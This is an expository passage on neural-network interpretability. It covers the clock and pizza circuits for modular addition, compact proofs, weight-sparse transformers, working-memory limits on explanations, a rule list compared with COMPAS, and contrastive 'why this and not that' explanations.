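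The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the point's coordinates, cos *wa* and sin *wa*. To add *b*, it has to rotate this point by a further *wb*.

Turning through an angle θ takes the point (1, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin θ, cos θ). Any point (*x*, *y*) is *x* times (1, 0) plus *y* times (0, 1), so it moves to (*x* cos θ − *y* sin θ, *x* sin θ + *y* cos θ). If we start from the point for *a* and turn it through *wb*, we must arrive at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*). The coordinates are therefore

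cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

The subtraction of 113 takes care of itself, because adding 113 means making *k* full turns, which end where they began. To score a possible answer *c*, the network turns the point back through *wc* and takes the first coordinate:

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

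This equals 1 for the right answer and less for any other. But with a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. If *k* is 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

This formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the answers to unseen sums got slightly better. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced it to guessing, while removing all the others improved its answers slightly.

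Some arbitrary-looking numbers remained. For frequency 14, the identity requires equal weights on its two products, but the network's weights were 44.6 and 43.6. A version with 44.1 for both captured 93% of the variance in that part of the computation. The formula also doesn't explain why the frequencies are 14 and 35 rather than, say, 13 and 36.

### Later corrections to the formula

Other researchers soon found networks that do modular addition differently from the "clock" networks above. These "pizza" networks work from the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets us identify a number below 15 from its remainders after division by 3 and 5. For example, 8 is the only such number that leaves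 remainders of 2 and 3.

In a pizza network for addition modulo 59, the units with frequency 15 raise the scores of answers spaced about four apart, since 59/15 is 3.93. Units with other frequencies raise the scores of answers with other spacings, and only the right answer gets a high score from all of them. If this is correct, the clock and pizza accounts conflict about the details of the calculation but match at a more abstract level.

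In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how the individual units combine. They studied a simpler 512-unit network that added two numbers, *x* and *y*, modulo 23. Each unit's input weights follow a cosine wave with one frequency, shifted by an angle φ called its phase. Its output weights follow a cosine of the same frequency with phase 2φ.

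The doubling is easiest to understand for units that square their input, which He and colleagues used for their theory. The square of cos(*wx* + φ) + cos(*wy* + φ) contains the term cos(*w*(*x* + *y*) + 2φ). The network multiplies this by the output weight for an answer *j*, cos(*wj* + 2φ), which gives

½ cos *w*(*x* + *y* − *j*) + ½ cos(*w*(*x* + *y* + *j*) + 4φ)

The left part is the useful score, and the right part is noise. Because the noise depends on φ, it cancels out across many units whose phases are evenly spread around the circle. He and colleagues compare this to majority voting.

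Some errors don't cancel. Multiplying out the rest of the square leaves peaks at 2*x* and 2*y*, half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 3 + 9, the highest peak is at 12, with smaller ones at 6 and 18. The network still answers correctly because the right peak is the highest, but the clean formula omits the other two.

He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. Several frequencies compete within each unit during training, and the random starting parameters determine which one wins. The 14 in the earlier network is probably arbitrary in this way, and a different random start could have produced another number. This explains the number's origin, but it also shows that a complete account of a network may have to include numbers determined only by chance.

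### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

We can also measure how much work an explanation saves someone who wants a guarantee about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) develops this idea. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's general description of the method, a program called a verifier takes the network's parameters and an explanation of the network, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A good proof is short (it needs little computation) and tight (the guaranteed accuracy is close to the real one).

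Suppose the simplified parole rule is official policy, and the parole board wants to know how often the network follows it for the 1,000 imaginary prisoners. Here are three possible proofs:

| Knowledge of the network that the proof uses | Calculations | Guaranteed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 995 |
| For given convictions and job status, refusals stop at a single age | 20 | 995 |
| The gap between the network's cut-off age and the policy's changes steadily with each conviction | 4 | 920 |

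If we know nothing about how the network works, we have to run it on every prisoner. If we know that each combination of convictions and job status has a single cut-off age, we only need to compare 20 cut-offs. If we also know that the gap between the cut-offs changes steadily, we can conclude that it is largest at zero or nine convictions. We check those cases with and without a job offer and find that the gap is never more than 3.4 years. Each gap therefore contains at most four ages, so at most 80 decisions can differ. This bound is loose because the largest gaps are for prisoners with no convictions, where the cut-offs are below age 20 and affect nobody.

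*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports the same trade-off for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Proofs that used more understanding of the network took less computation. The tightness of the proven bound on performance also measured the quality of the explanation, since a verifier has to use the worst case for anything the explanation gets wrong or leaves out.

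That assumption becomes a bigger problem in larger networks. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 small errors, each up to 0.01 in size and with no pattern. A proof must allow for all of them having the same sign and adding up to 1, although independent errors would typically add up to about 0.1 or less. The study identifies this build-up of errors as a key obstacle and suggests settling for guarantees about typical cases. Its networks had only one layer and no feedforward blocks, one part of the proof was hard to shorten, and the proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the networks. The evidence that understanding shortens proofs is encouraging, but it comes from very simple models.

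### Training most weights to be zero

Engineers can also try to build networks that have short descriptions from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The team at OpenAI then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it to a fixed standard while holding everything outside the circuit at its average activity. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

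The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the text has to end, a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value from that position. This value determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and predicted that this would make the model close nested lists wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that correctly predicts a surprising failure is much more convincing than one that only fits known cases.

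Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes both the heavy computation and this size limit as problems.

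Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Their explanations also still need some numbers. The bracket circuit represents the depth of a list by the strength of a signal, so a full explanation has to account for how strong the signal is as well as whether it is on. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

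It is also unclear how well these small circuits represent the models. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the comparison on three language tasks, where sparse models also usually had smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

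One explanation, suggested by a commenter, is that anyone who deletes most of a large network can choose the deletions so that their side effects add up to almost any desired answer. On another task, many of the circuits failed whenever the two people in a sentence had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those cases right. The post's author set the deleted parts to zero, which may have made the results worse, whereas Gao and colleagues used the average. The author blames the search for circuits and draws no conclusion against sparse training itself.

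Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by testing one weight at a time. They deleted a weight, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short test that picked out those places. They accepted the test if restoring the weight only in those places repaired at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%.

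On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues reliably passed, as did 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description of this kind. The accepted descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not why it has its particular value.

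Other researchers limit the number of active units instead of the number of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 units in each feedforward block to be active on any token. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 units reproduced the model's prediction, and the median was 12. Each circuit explains a single prediction, whereas those of Gao and colleagues cover a whole task.

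Special training may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons in an ordinary language model are enough to control whether its verbs agree with their subjects. That is a small number for a language model, though still large for a rule that fits in one sentence.

### Whether most learned concepts have a short form

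In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording doubt that most trained networks have short descriptions. A player who follows three rules will never lose at noughts and crosses. People have written instruction books for Go for centuries, but however many rules a player has learned, the ones they haven't learned still contain a lot of useful information. Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising objects is like Go, because the world is full of facts that can't be derived from anything simpler. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them.

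They propose describing how the network came about. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and a short list covers its architecture, objective and learning rule. The rest of the information comes from the training data, which we can only point to. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) accepts that the data are the awkward part of this proposal, and asks whether a theory of vision would have to include ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs. It also suggests that shorter descriptions remain to be found, since only certain sets of weights work well.

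The case for short descriptions starts from the fact that a network must capture some regularity to succeed on new examples. Nina thinks that for many questions we will need far fewer dimensions than a network has parameters, because compression means choosing a signal we care about and discarding the rest as noise. One reader of her post doubted that we know which signals are important. Her argument is also about lossy descriptions, so it doesn't give us a short description of the whole classifier.

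Success on new examples doesn't guarantee a short description either. A nearest-neighbour classifier can work well on new inputs, but its description includes the entire training set, because it gives each input the label of the most similar training example.

The figures that Lillicrap and Kording cite are compatible with both views. Researchers couldn't readily compress networks for ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, which take 1.6 million bits at 16 bits each. The standard training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, so its labels take about 12.8 million bits. The compressed network is therefore only an eighth as long as the labels it predicts, not counting the bits needed to correct its mistakes. But at 12 bits per word, 1.6 million bits would still fill a book of 133,000 words. The limit of 100,000 parameters comes from the methods of the time and isn't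 a proven minimum, but it would have to fall a long way before the network was short by human standards.

People who ask for a short explanation usually want one that is also quick to use, so the number of bits can't be the whole measure. In Go, "Choose a move that wins against every reply, or failing that one that avoids defeat" describes perfect play in a sentence, but nobody can carry it out. AlphaZero learned chess from its own games, so the rules of chess, the training program and its random starting numbers are in principle enough to recreate the trained network. Together they are far shorter than the network, but nobody would accept them as an explanation of why AlphaZero made a particular move. Lillicrap and Kording allow for speed when they say that Go has no known compact formula for valuing a position instantaneously.

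### The case of "detects cats"

"It detects cats" is short, contains no numbers, and is quick for people to use. But like "It accepts chairs", it is short only because the reader already has the concept. In a notation without the word "cat", the description would have to include much of what people know about cats, just as it would for balloons. "It detects cats" therefore only seems to refute Lillicrap and Kording, whose example of something we can't explain is how a network tells cats from dogs.

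The classifier's mistakes make its description longer. If it is wrong about 10,000 of a million photographs, with no pattern to the mistakes, identifying them takes at least 81,000 bits, or about 6,700 words at 12 bits each, and another million photographs would add another 10,000 mistakes to identify. If it instead counts every lynx as a cat, we only need to add "and lynxes". Success on new photographs doesn't show which kind of mistake the classifier makes.

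A short description of the training can suggest how to test a classifier. For example, if it learned from photographs that people had labelled, and nearly all the cats were indoors, we could try it on a cat in a field. The description doesn't predict the result, because the same photographs could have produced a network that identifies cats by the shape of their ears or one that relies on the presence of a sofa.

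## Explanations small enough for human working memory

The exact sum for the parole network contains only four numbers, but few people could apply it in their heads. They would have to remember the result of 0.56 × 3 while they worked out 0.53 × 2.4, then subtract one from the other while still remembering the job offer. The simplified rule is also short on paper, but it is much easier to use because it only adds and compares a few small numbers, so a person has less to hold in mind.

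Working memory holds a small amount of information while a person reasons with it. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller noted that people can repeat back about seven items after hearing them once. This number changed little when each item carried more information, so he measured the limit in chunks. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that stopped people from rehearsing or regrouping the items, and put the limit at about four chunks.

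How much fits into four chunks depends on what a person already knows. Miller described how the psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to hear strings of 0s and 1s in groups and to store each group as an ordinary number, so that 101 became 5. Smith could then repeat about 40 binary digits. In 1973 Chase and Simon showed positions from real chess games to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each. The master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others. He did better on the real positions because he knew a great many common arrangements and could remember each as a unit.

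McCluskey's third goal therefore makes sense only for a particular audience. It could require the whole explanation to fit into that audience's working memory at once, along with any intermediate results, or only the part someone is using at the moment. A list of four rules can fit as a whole, but a long proof can't.

### Michie's human window

The British AI researcher Donald Michie thought that a program could be too big for people in two ways. His *Human Window on the World* (1985) describes a program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977 for the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson's machine worked backwards through all four million positions and stored the best move for each in a table. The program plays perfectly but contains no explanation of its moves. Walter Browne, a US champion, bet he could beat it with the queen, and failed to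 win within the 50 moves the rules allow. After studying the endgame, he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, place Thompson's table, which needs a large memory but only a single look-up, at one end of a range of programs for this endgame. A program at the other end contains only the rules of chess and searches through the possible continuations, which takes little memory but a great deal of calculation. Programs between them store rules for whole classes of positions, or divide the endgame into smaller games with their own goals.

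Dividing the game saves a lot of work because the number of continuations grows exponentially with depth. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking 12 turns ahead means examining 10¹² continuations, but three searches of four turns each examine only 30,000 in total. Michie's "human window" is the part of the range where a person can manage both the storage and the calculation. The one-sentence recipe for perfect Go falls outside it because it requires too much calculation. Van Emden and Vellino argue that programs in the middle of the range also use the fewest computing resources, so concepts that help people can save computing resources too.

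Michie's *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) added intelligibility to the aims of machine learning, alongside making a program's information more accurate, more plentiful, cheaper or faster. In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria. A system meets the weak criterion if it predicts better as it gets more data. The strong criterion also requires it to state what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who studied only the training data.

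The parole network meets the weak criterion if more records would improve it. A decision tree with a billion nodes meets the strong one, although nobody could learn anything from it. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) points out that intelligibility in Michie's sense is a relation between the system, its message and the person who receives it. The system may therefore use any internal representation, as long as its explanations fit the human window. AlphaZero's chess lessons came close to meeting the ultra-strong criterion, but the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without the lessons.

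Muggleton and colleagues made the ultra-strong criterion measurable by testing how accurately people from a given population classify new cases after studying a rule and putting it away. If these people average 80% and others who studied only the examples average 65%, the first group learned something from the rule. The team's experiment with relational concepts was the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

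One of Muggleton and colleagues' programs shows why a helper concept without a meaningful name can burden memory. In it, X is *p* of Y if X is *p1* of someone who is *p1* of Y. Two more lines define *p1* as being someone's father or mother. They measure a program's size by counting every occurrence of a relation or variable, which gives 21 here. Without *p1*, the program would need separate lines for a father's father, a father's mother and so on, and its size would be 36.

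A reader who recognises *p1* as "parent" can forget the definitions and remember the whole program as "grandparent", which is one chunk. A reader who doesn't has to remember an unfamiliar symbol as well as the rule that uses it. So a helper concept can shorten a program without making it easier to hold in mind.

### Rules that helped and rules that did harm

A correct rule can also leave people worse off than no rule. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people using rules that a program had learned for winning at noughts and crosses. Three early trials showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already knew the game. The team therefore disguised it as the "Island Game", in which players win by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The moves and winning lines match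 those of noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

The program's rules rely on pairs. A player has a pair if two of their marks are in the same line and the third square is empty. Everyone in the experiment learned what a pair was, chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine more, and then was tested again on the original positions, rotated or flipped. During practice, everyone found out which of two moves was right. One group also received explanations, in words and pictures based on the program's rules, of why the right move worked and the wrong one didn't.

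The team recruited 90 people online and compared 58 who had scored near the average on the first test, 29 in each group.

| Moves needed to win | The program's rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One | Make a move that wins | No clear effect |
| Two | Make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none | Better play (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make a move that gives you exactly one pair and, once your opponent has blocked it, lets you use the two-move rule | Worse play (p = 0.005) |

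The p-values mean that if the explanations had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 3% and 0.5% of the time.

Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. One concerns learning the rule, which they assume people do by searching through possible rules. Their program builds each line of a rule by choosing one of four templates and filling up to three slots, each with one of two basic relations. That allows 4 × 2³ = 32 lines, and 32ⁿ rules of *n* lines. In general, with *m* templates, *p* relations and at most *j* conditions per line, there are *m*ⁿ × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ possible rules. There are 1,024 possible rules with two lines, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven, the length of the three-move rule.

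The other limit is the effort of using the rule. Ai and colleagues measure this by counting the symbols a person has to keep track of, so a board counts as 10 (nine squares and a label) and trying out one move on it as 34. A rule helps only if it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. The two-move rule helps because players can count pairs instead of imagining the opponent's replies. "Make a move that wins" doesn't help, because players look for such a move anyway.

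The theory fits the results, but the team didn't set the first limit in advance. They inferred it from some participants' descriptions of their strategies, estimating that people recruited online could learn about two lines of a rule and students about four. Nobody described a three-move strategy well, so it is plausible that people remembered only part of the rule and misapplied it. A separate test on students showed no significant effect, but it had only nine usable participants, two of whom received no explanations. The evidence of harm therefore comes from one game and one online sample.

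An older program for learning chess endgames limited each definition to seven clauses, give or take two, based on Miller's number. The Island Game results suggest that this limit is too high for people new to a subject.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Two rules with the same number of lines can differ a lot in difficulty. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage and colleagues wrote sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. They varied the length of the rules, how many new concepts they introduced, and how often terms recurred. Participants had to work out what the rules would recommend, check whether a given recommendation followed from them, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would change the recommendation.

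New concepts slowed people down more than repeated terms did, in both subject areas and all three tasks. Complexity affected speed much more than accuracy, probably because the rules stayed on the screen. People were also slower when a new concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. This counts against inventing terms to shorten an explanation, though Lage's participants had little time to get used to the new words. A new term is another item to remember, and it becomes a useful chunk only with practice.

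In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied whether a small model helps people notice its mistakes. Across a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and either showed its weights or hid them. The versions made practically the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

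People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output, so the model did well on Lipton's criterion of simulatability. But they didn't make better use of its advice. The model priced one unusual apartment, with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, much too high, and people who could see the weights were less likely to correct such mistakes than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded participants with information, so they may have paid less attention to the odd apartment.

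An explanation can thus be small enough to use and still distract people from the facts that would show it is wrong. To notice the error, people had to compare the model with what they knew about apartments. That knowledge also takes up working memory, so an explanation that fills all four chunks leaves no room for it.

### A rule list for predicting re-arrest

Rules that fit in working memory can be as accurate as much more complicated systems. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) compared a short list of rules with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The company behind COMPAS keeps the formula secret. Its questionnaire has 137 questions, though the company says the risk score uses only a few of the answers.

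The list predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. The user goes down it and stops at the first rule that applies:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Here is what it predicts for three invented people:

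| Person | Rule that applies | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 19 with no prior offences | 1 | Arrest |
| Woman of 22 with two prior offences | 2 | Arrest |
| Man of 24 with three prior offences | 4 | No arrest |

Each of them can check the prediction and see what would have changed it. The 24-year-old man would have received the opposite prediction a year earlier. The 19-year-old man can see that the list would have predicted no arrest for a woman with the same age and record, which he may well consider unfair. Someone who remembers the first three rules can treat everyone else as low-risk, so the list fits even within Cowan's limit of four chunks.

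The learning algorithm scores a list by adding a penalty for each rule to the share of training cases the list gets wrong, then proves that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower score. With a penalty of 0.005, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects more than 0.5% of the cases. Angelino and colleagues report that the algorithm takes seconds on practical problems. On records from Broward County in Florida, the list and COMPAS are each right about two times in three.

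Other simple methods, such as the whole-number scoring system for released prisoners, do about as well. In 2018 Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on the Broward County records, and that a weighted sum of just age and number of prior offences was right about 67% of the time. The records seem to allow only mediocre predictions, and a few facts about a defendant are enough to make them.

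However, the rule list replaces COMPAS but doesn't explain it. Two classifiers that are each correct for 66% of people could disagree on as many as 68% of them, if they never made a mistake on the same person. A defendant whom COMPAS has rated as high-risk therefore can't use the list to find out why. But a court that hasn't yet chosen a system could adopt the list and give every defendant the actual reason for the list's prediction.

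### Why this is harder for images and text

The rule list benefits from work that people did before any learning began. "Prior offence" is one column in a table, but it stands for an event, a charge and a decision about what to record, which the police and courts had already combined into one chunk. Nobody has grouped a photograph's pixels in this way, so the classifier receives only a grid of brightness values.

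The blog post *Interpretability in ML* uses decision trees that classify handwritten digits to illustrate the problem. One tree used features with familiar meanings, such as average brightness, width, height and number of corners. It classified about 33% of its training images correctly with three levels of tests, and about 50% with ten. A three-level tree that tested single pixels also got about 50% right, but there was no apparent reason for the pixels it tested.

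Even the best three-level tree can't identify all ten digits, because it has at most eight endpoints. A ten-level tree can have up to 1,023 tests, far too many to remember, and even at that depth the familiar features didn't work well. These quick demonstrations used only a handful of hand-picked features. Better features would surely raise the scores, but someone would have to find them first.

Text is difficult for similar reasons. A column that records whether a film review contains the word "good" is easy to understand, but "not as good as the trailer" contains the word and is a criticism. To handle such phrases, a rule needs either many exceptions or a concept such as "praises the film", and recognising praise is most of the original task.

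Sometimes a picture can turn many numbers into a few chunks. The post also describes a simple digit classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight. A reader can't make sense of the weights as a list, but when the author arranged them as an image, the ones for "0" formed a rough ring. A person can take in the ring at a glance, although it shows only the general pattern of the weights, not their values.

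Another approach is to use neural networks to find features that have names, and combine those features with a short set of rules. Baskar and colleagues discuss a system that diagnoses Covid-19 from chest X-rays in this way. Several networks estimate the probability of signs that doctors already know, such as an enlarged heart, and a decision tree combines the estimates. In one case, the system's explanation for why a patient didn't have Covid was that the probability of an enlarged heart was high, while the probabilities of air-space opacification (cloudy patches in the lungs), emphysema, a collapsed lung and fibrosis were low.

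A senior radiologist objected that the explanation didn't mention an opacification in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. By Baskar and colleagues' criteria, the explanation was intelligible, since the radiologist understood it well enough to refute it. The short explanation was useful because it showed where the system and the doctor disagreed. But the likely source of the error was the network that had rated opacification as improbable, and the explanation didn't include a reason for that rating.

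### Proofs, programs and layers

Mathematicians and programmers understand many things that nobody can hold in mind all at once. One example is the proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The version that Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published in 1997 shows that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of 633 arrangements of countries, and that none of these arrangements can occur in such a map. This outline fits easily into working memory. A computer checked the 633 arrangements, and a mathematician who doubts one can examine it separately.

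Programs have layers too, so a programmer can use a function that sorts a list without thinking about how it works. If every part of an explanation consisted of four smaller parts, 16 levels would be enough for 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, items at the bottom, which is roughly the number of parameters in Gemma-3-4B-IT. Someone could get from the top to any item in 16 steps without considering more than four parts at a time. Layers make an explanation easier to hold in mind but don't make it shorter, so reading all the items would still take over a century.

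McCluskey's third goal is much less restrictive if people only have to hold one part in working memory at a time. But a network's parameters don't come arranged in layers of such parts. Grouping them helps only if each group has a description that people can rely on without looking inside it, so dividing four billion numbers into arbitrary groups of four isn't enough. A programmer can forget how a sorting function works because "it returns the same items in order" is enough to predict what the rest of the program will do with the result.

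Suppose we describe the parole network's unit *h₁* as "his record is long for his age" and treat the description as simply true or false. It is true of the 24-year-old man with three convictions, for whom *h₁* is 1.3, and would still be true if he had two, which would make *h₁* 0.5. But the network refuses him parole with three convictions and grants it with two. The description leaves out how long the record is, which affects the next layer's output. So a description has to preserve every distinction that affects the layers above it. It can leave out others, such as whether the network stores 1.3 or stores 2.6 and halves the weight on it.

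Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, show how easily a higher layer can lose such distinctions. They discuss decision trees with dozens of conditions per branch, which a person can follow in small parts but not as a whole. They suggest replacing exact conditions, such as a width above 5, a length above 10 and a weight below 6, with "a large light object". If a bucket is an example, we could say the class contains objects like buckets.

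Each step makes the branch easier to remember and less exact. "Large" no longer separates a width of 4.9 from one of 5.1. "Like a bucket" might lead someone to leave out a kite, which meets all three conditions, or to include a bucket full of sand, which is too heavy. The result gives a good general idea of the class, but nobody could reliably rebuild the branch from it.

Small errors in the descriptions also add up. If a conclusion depends on 50 parts, and each description is right 99% of the time, all 50 will be right only about 61% of the time if their errors are independent. Mathematicians avoid this problem because a lemma, a small result proved for use in a larger proof, has no exceptions, whereas researchers' labels for a network's features usually have some. Anyone who relied on the false label "the sum ends in 5" would expect that feature to be active for 27 + 38, and would then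 misunderstand every later step that used it.

The parts must also affect one another only in ways that their descriptions mention. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. He argued that such systems are common in nature, and that we might be unable to understand a complex system that wasn't built this way. Programmers work hard to keep the parts of a program separate. Ordinary training doesn't require this of a network, so researchers have to find out for each network whether its computation divides into such parts.

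Even good layers take time to learn. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people to sort objects by weight, using pictures of fruit and a balance. Some people first learned to merge two sorted rows into one, which is a step in an efficient sorting method, and then practised sorting. Others practised sorting first. Half of each group also received explanations of merging that came from rules a program had learned.

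The team analysed results from 79 people. Those who had learned merging first sorted significantly better in the final test (p = 0.001), but the explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting scores. Learning merging first may have helped because merging had become a chunk that people could use when sorting. But these people also practised sorting shortly before the final test, while the others had a merging lesson between their sorting practice and the test, so more recent practice could explain some of the difference.

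## Leaving out what does not matter in the case at hand

McCluskey's fourth goal is an explanation that covers only the context at hand and hides the parts that matter only in more obscure ones. For example, an employee with one salary and no other income needs perhaps a page of the tax code. Everything on that page is true for her, but it would badly mislead a farmer.

Suppose a parole board is hearing only 50-year-olds. It can replace the parole network with the rule "refuse anyone with at least five convictions, or at least six if he has a job offer". This rule agrees with the network about every 50-year-old, yet it contains no decimals and doesn't mention age. The simplified rule from earlier is about as short, but it has to cover all ages and makes a few mistakes.

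An explanation that meets this goal may still be long. A company with branches in twelve countries could need hundreds of pages of tax law even after its lawyers have removed everything that doesn't apply. A short explanation can also be irrelevant. "A job offer counts in your favour" is true of the man of 24 with three convictions, but it doesn't explain why the network refused him, because he already has a job offer.

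The board's case is easy because somebody stated the context. People who want an explanation usually just ask "why?", so the explainer has to work out what context they have in mind.

### Why this and not that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller concluded that people rarely want to know all the causes of an event. They want to know why it happened instead of something else, often something they had expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who surveyed interpretability) called the event the fact and the alternative the foil.

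Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" is good if the foil is leaving the door closed. It is useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat was a reason to do either. Peter Lipton's Difference Condition rules out such answers by requiring a contrastive explanation to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

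The man of 24 could compare himself with two other prisoners, both of whom the network released:

| Prisoner | Age | Convictions | Job offer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man who asks | 24 | 3 | Yes | 0.228 |
| Adam | 24 | 2 | Yes | −0.332 |
| Ben | 34 | 3 | Yes | −0.302 |

If he asks why the network released Adam and not him, the answer is his third conviction. Age doesn't matter here, because they are both 24. If he asks the same about Ben, the answer is his own age, and his convictions don't matter. Both answers explain the same decision, which the network made using one sum, but they cite different terms in that sum.

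He might also ask why he has to stay in prison when he could have gone home with an electronic tag. The network can only output "refuse" or "release", so no one could find the answer inside it. He would have to ask whoever decided that there should be only two outcomes.

A classifier with many categories has many more foils. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) gives the example of a program that labels a photograph "indigo bunting", a small blue bird. The colour blue explains why the program didn't answer "chickadee", but not why it didn't answer "denim pants". The wings and beak would be a better reason for that.

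Some experimental evidence suggests that people select reasons this way when they classify things. Miller describes a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which some participants described robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a category. Those who explained mentioned fewer features and focused on the ones that distinguished one category from another.

Van Bouwel and Weber don't accept that every "why" has a foil. They think people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about, and that a good answer then has to trace an unbroken chain of causes, which a foil can't shorten.

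When the asker doesn't state the foil, Miller suggests using the normal case. People explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 by its faulty seals and ignore the oxygen in the atmosphere, because every launch has oxygen. A program that diagnoses glaucoma could compare a patient with typical people who don't have it. But somebody has to decide what is typical. The explanation given to the man of 24 would cite his age if he were compared with a typical prisoner of 40, but his convictions if he were compared with a typical prisoner of 24.

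### Fitting a simple rule near one case

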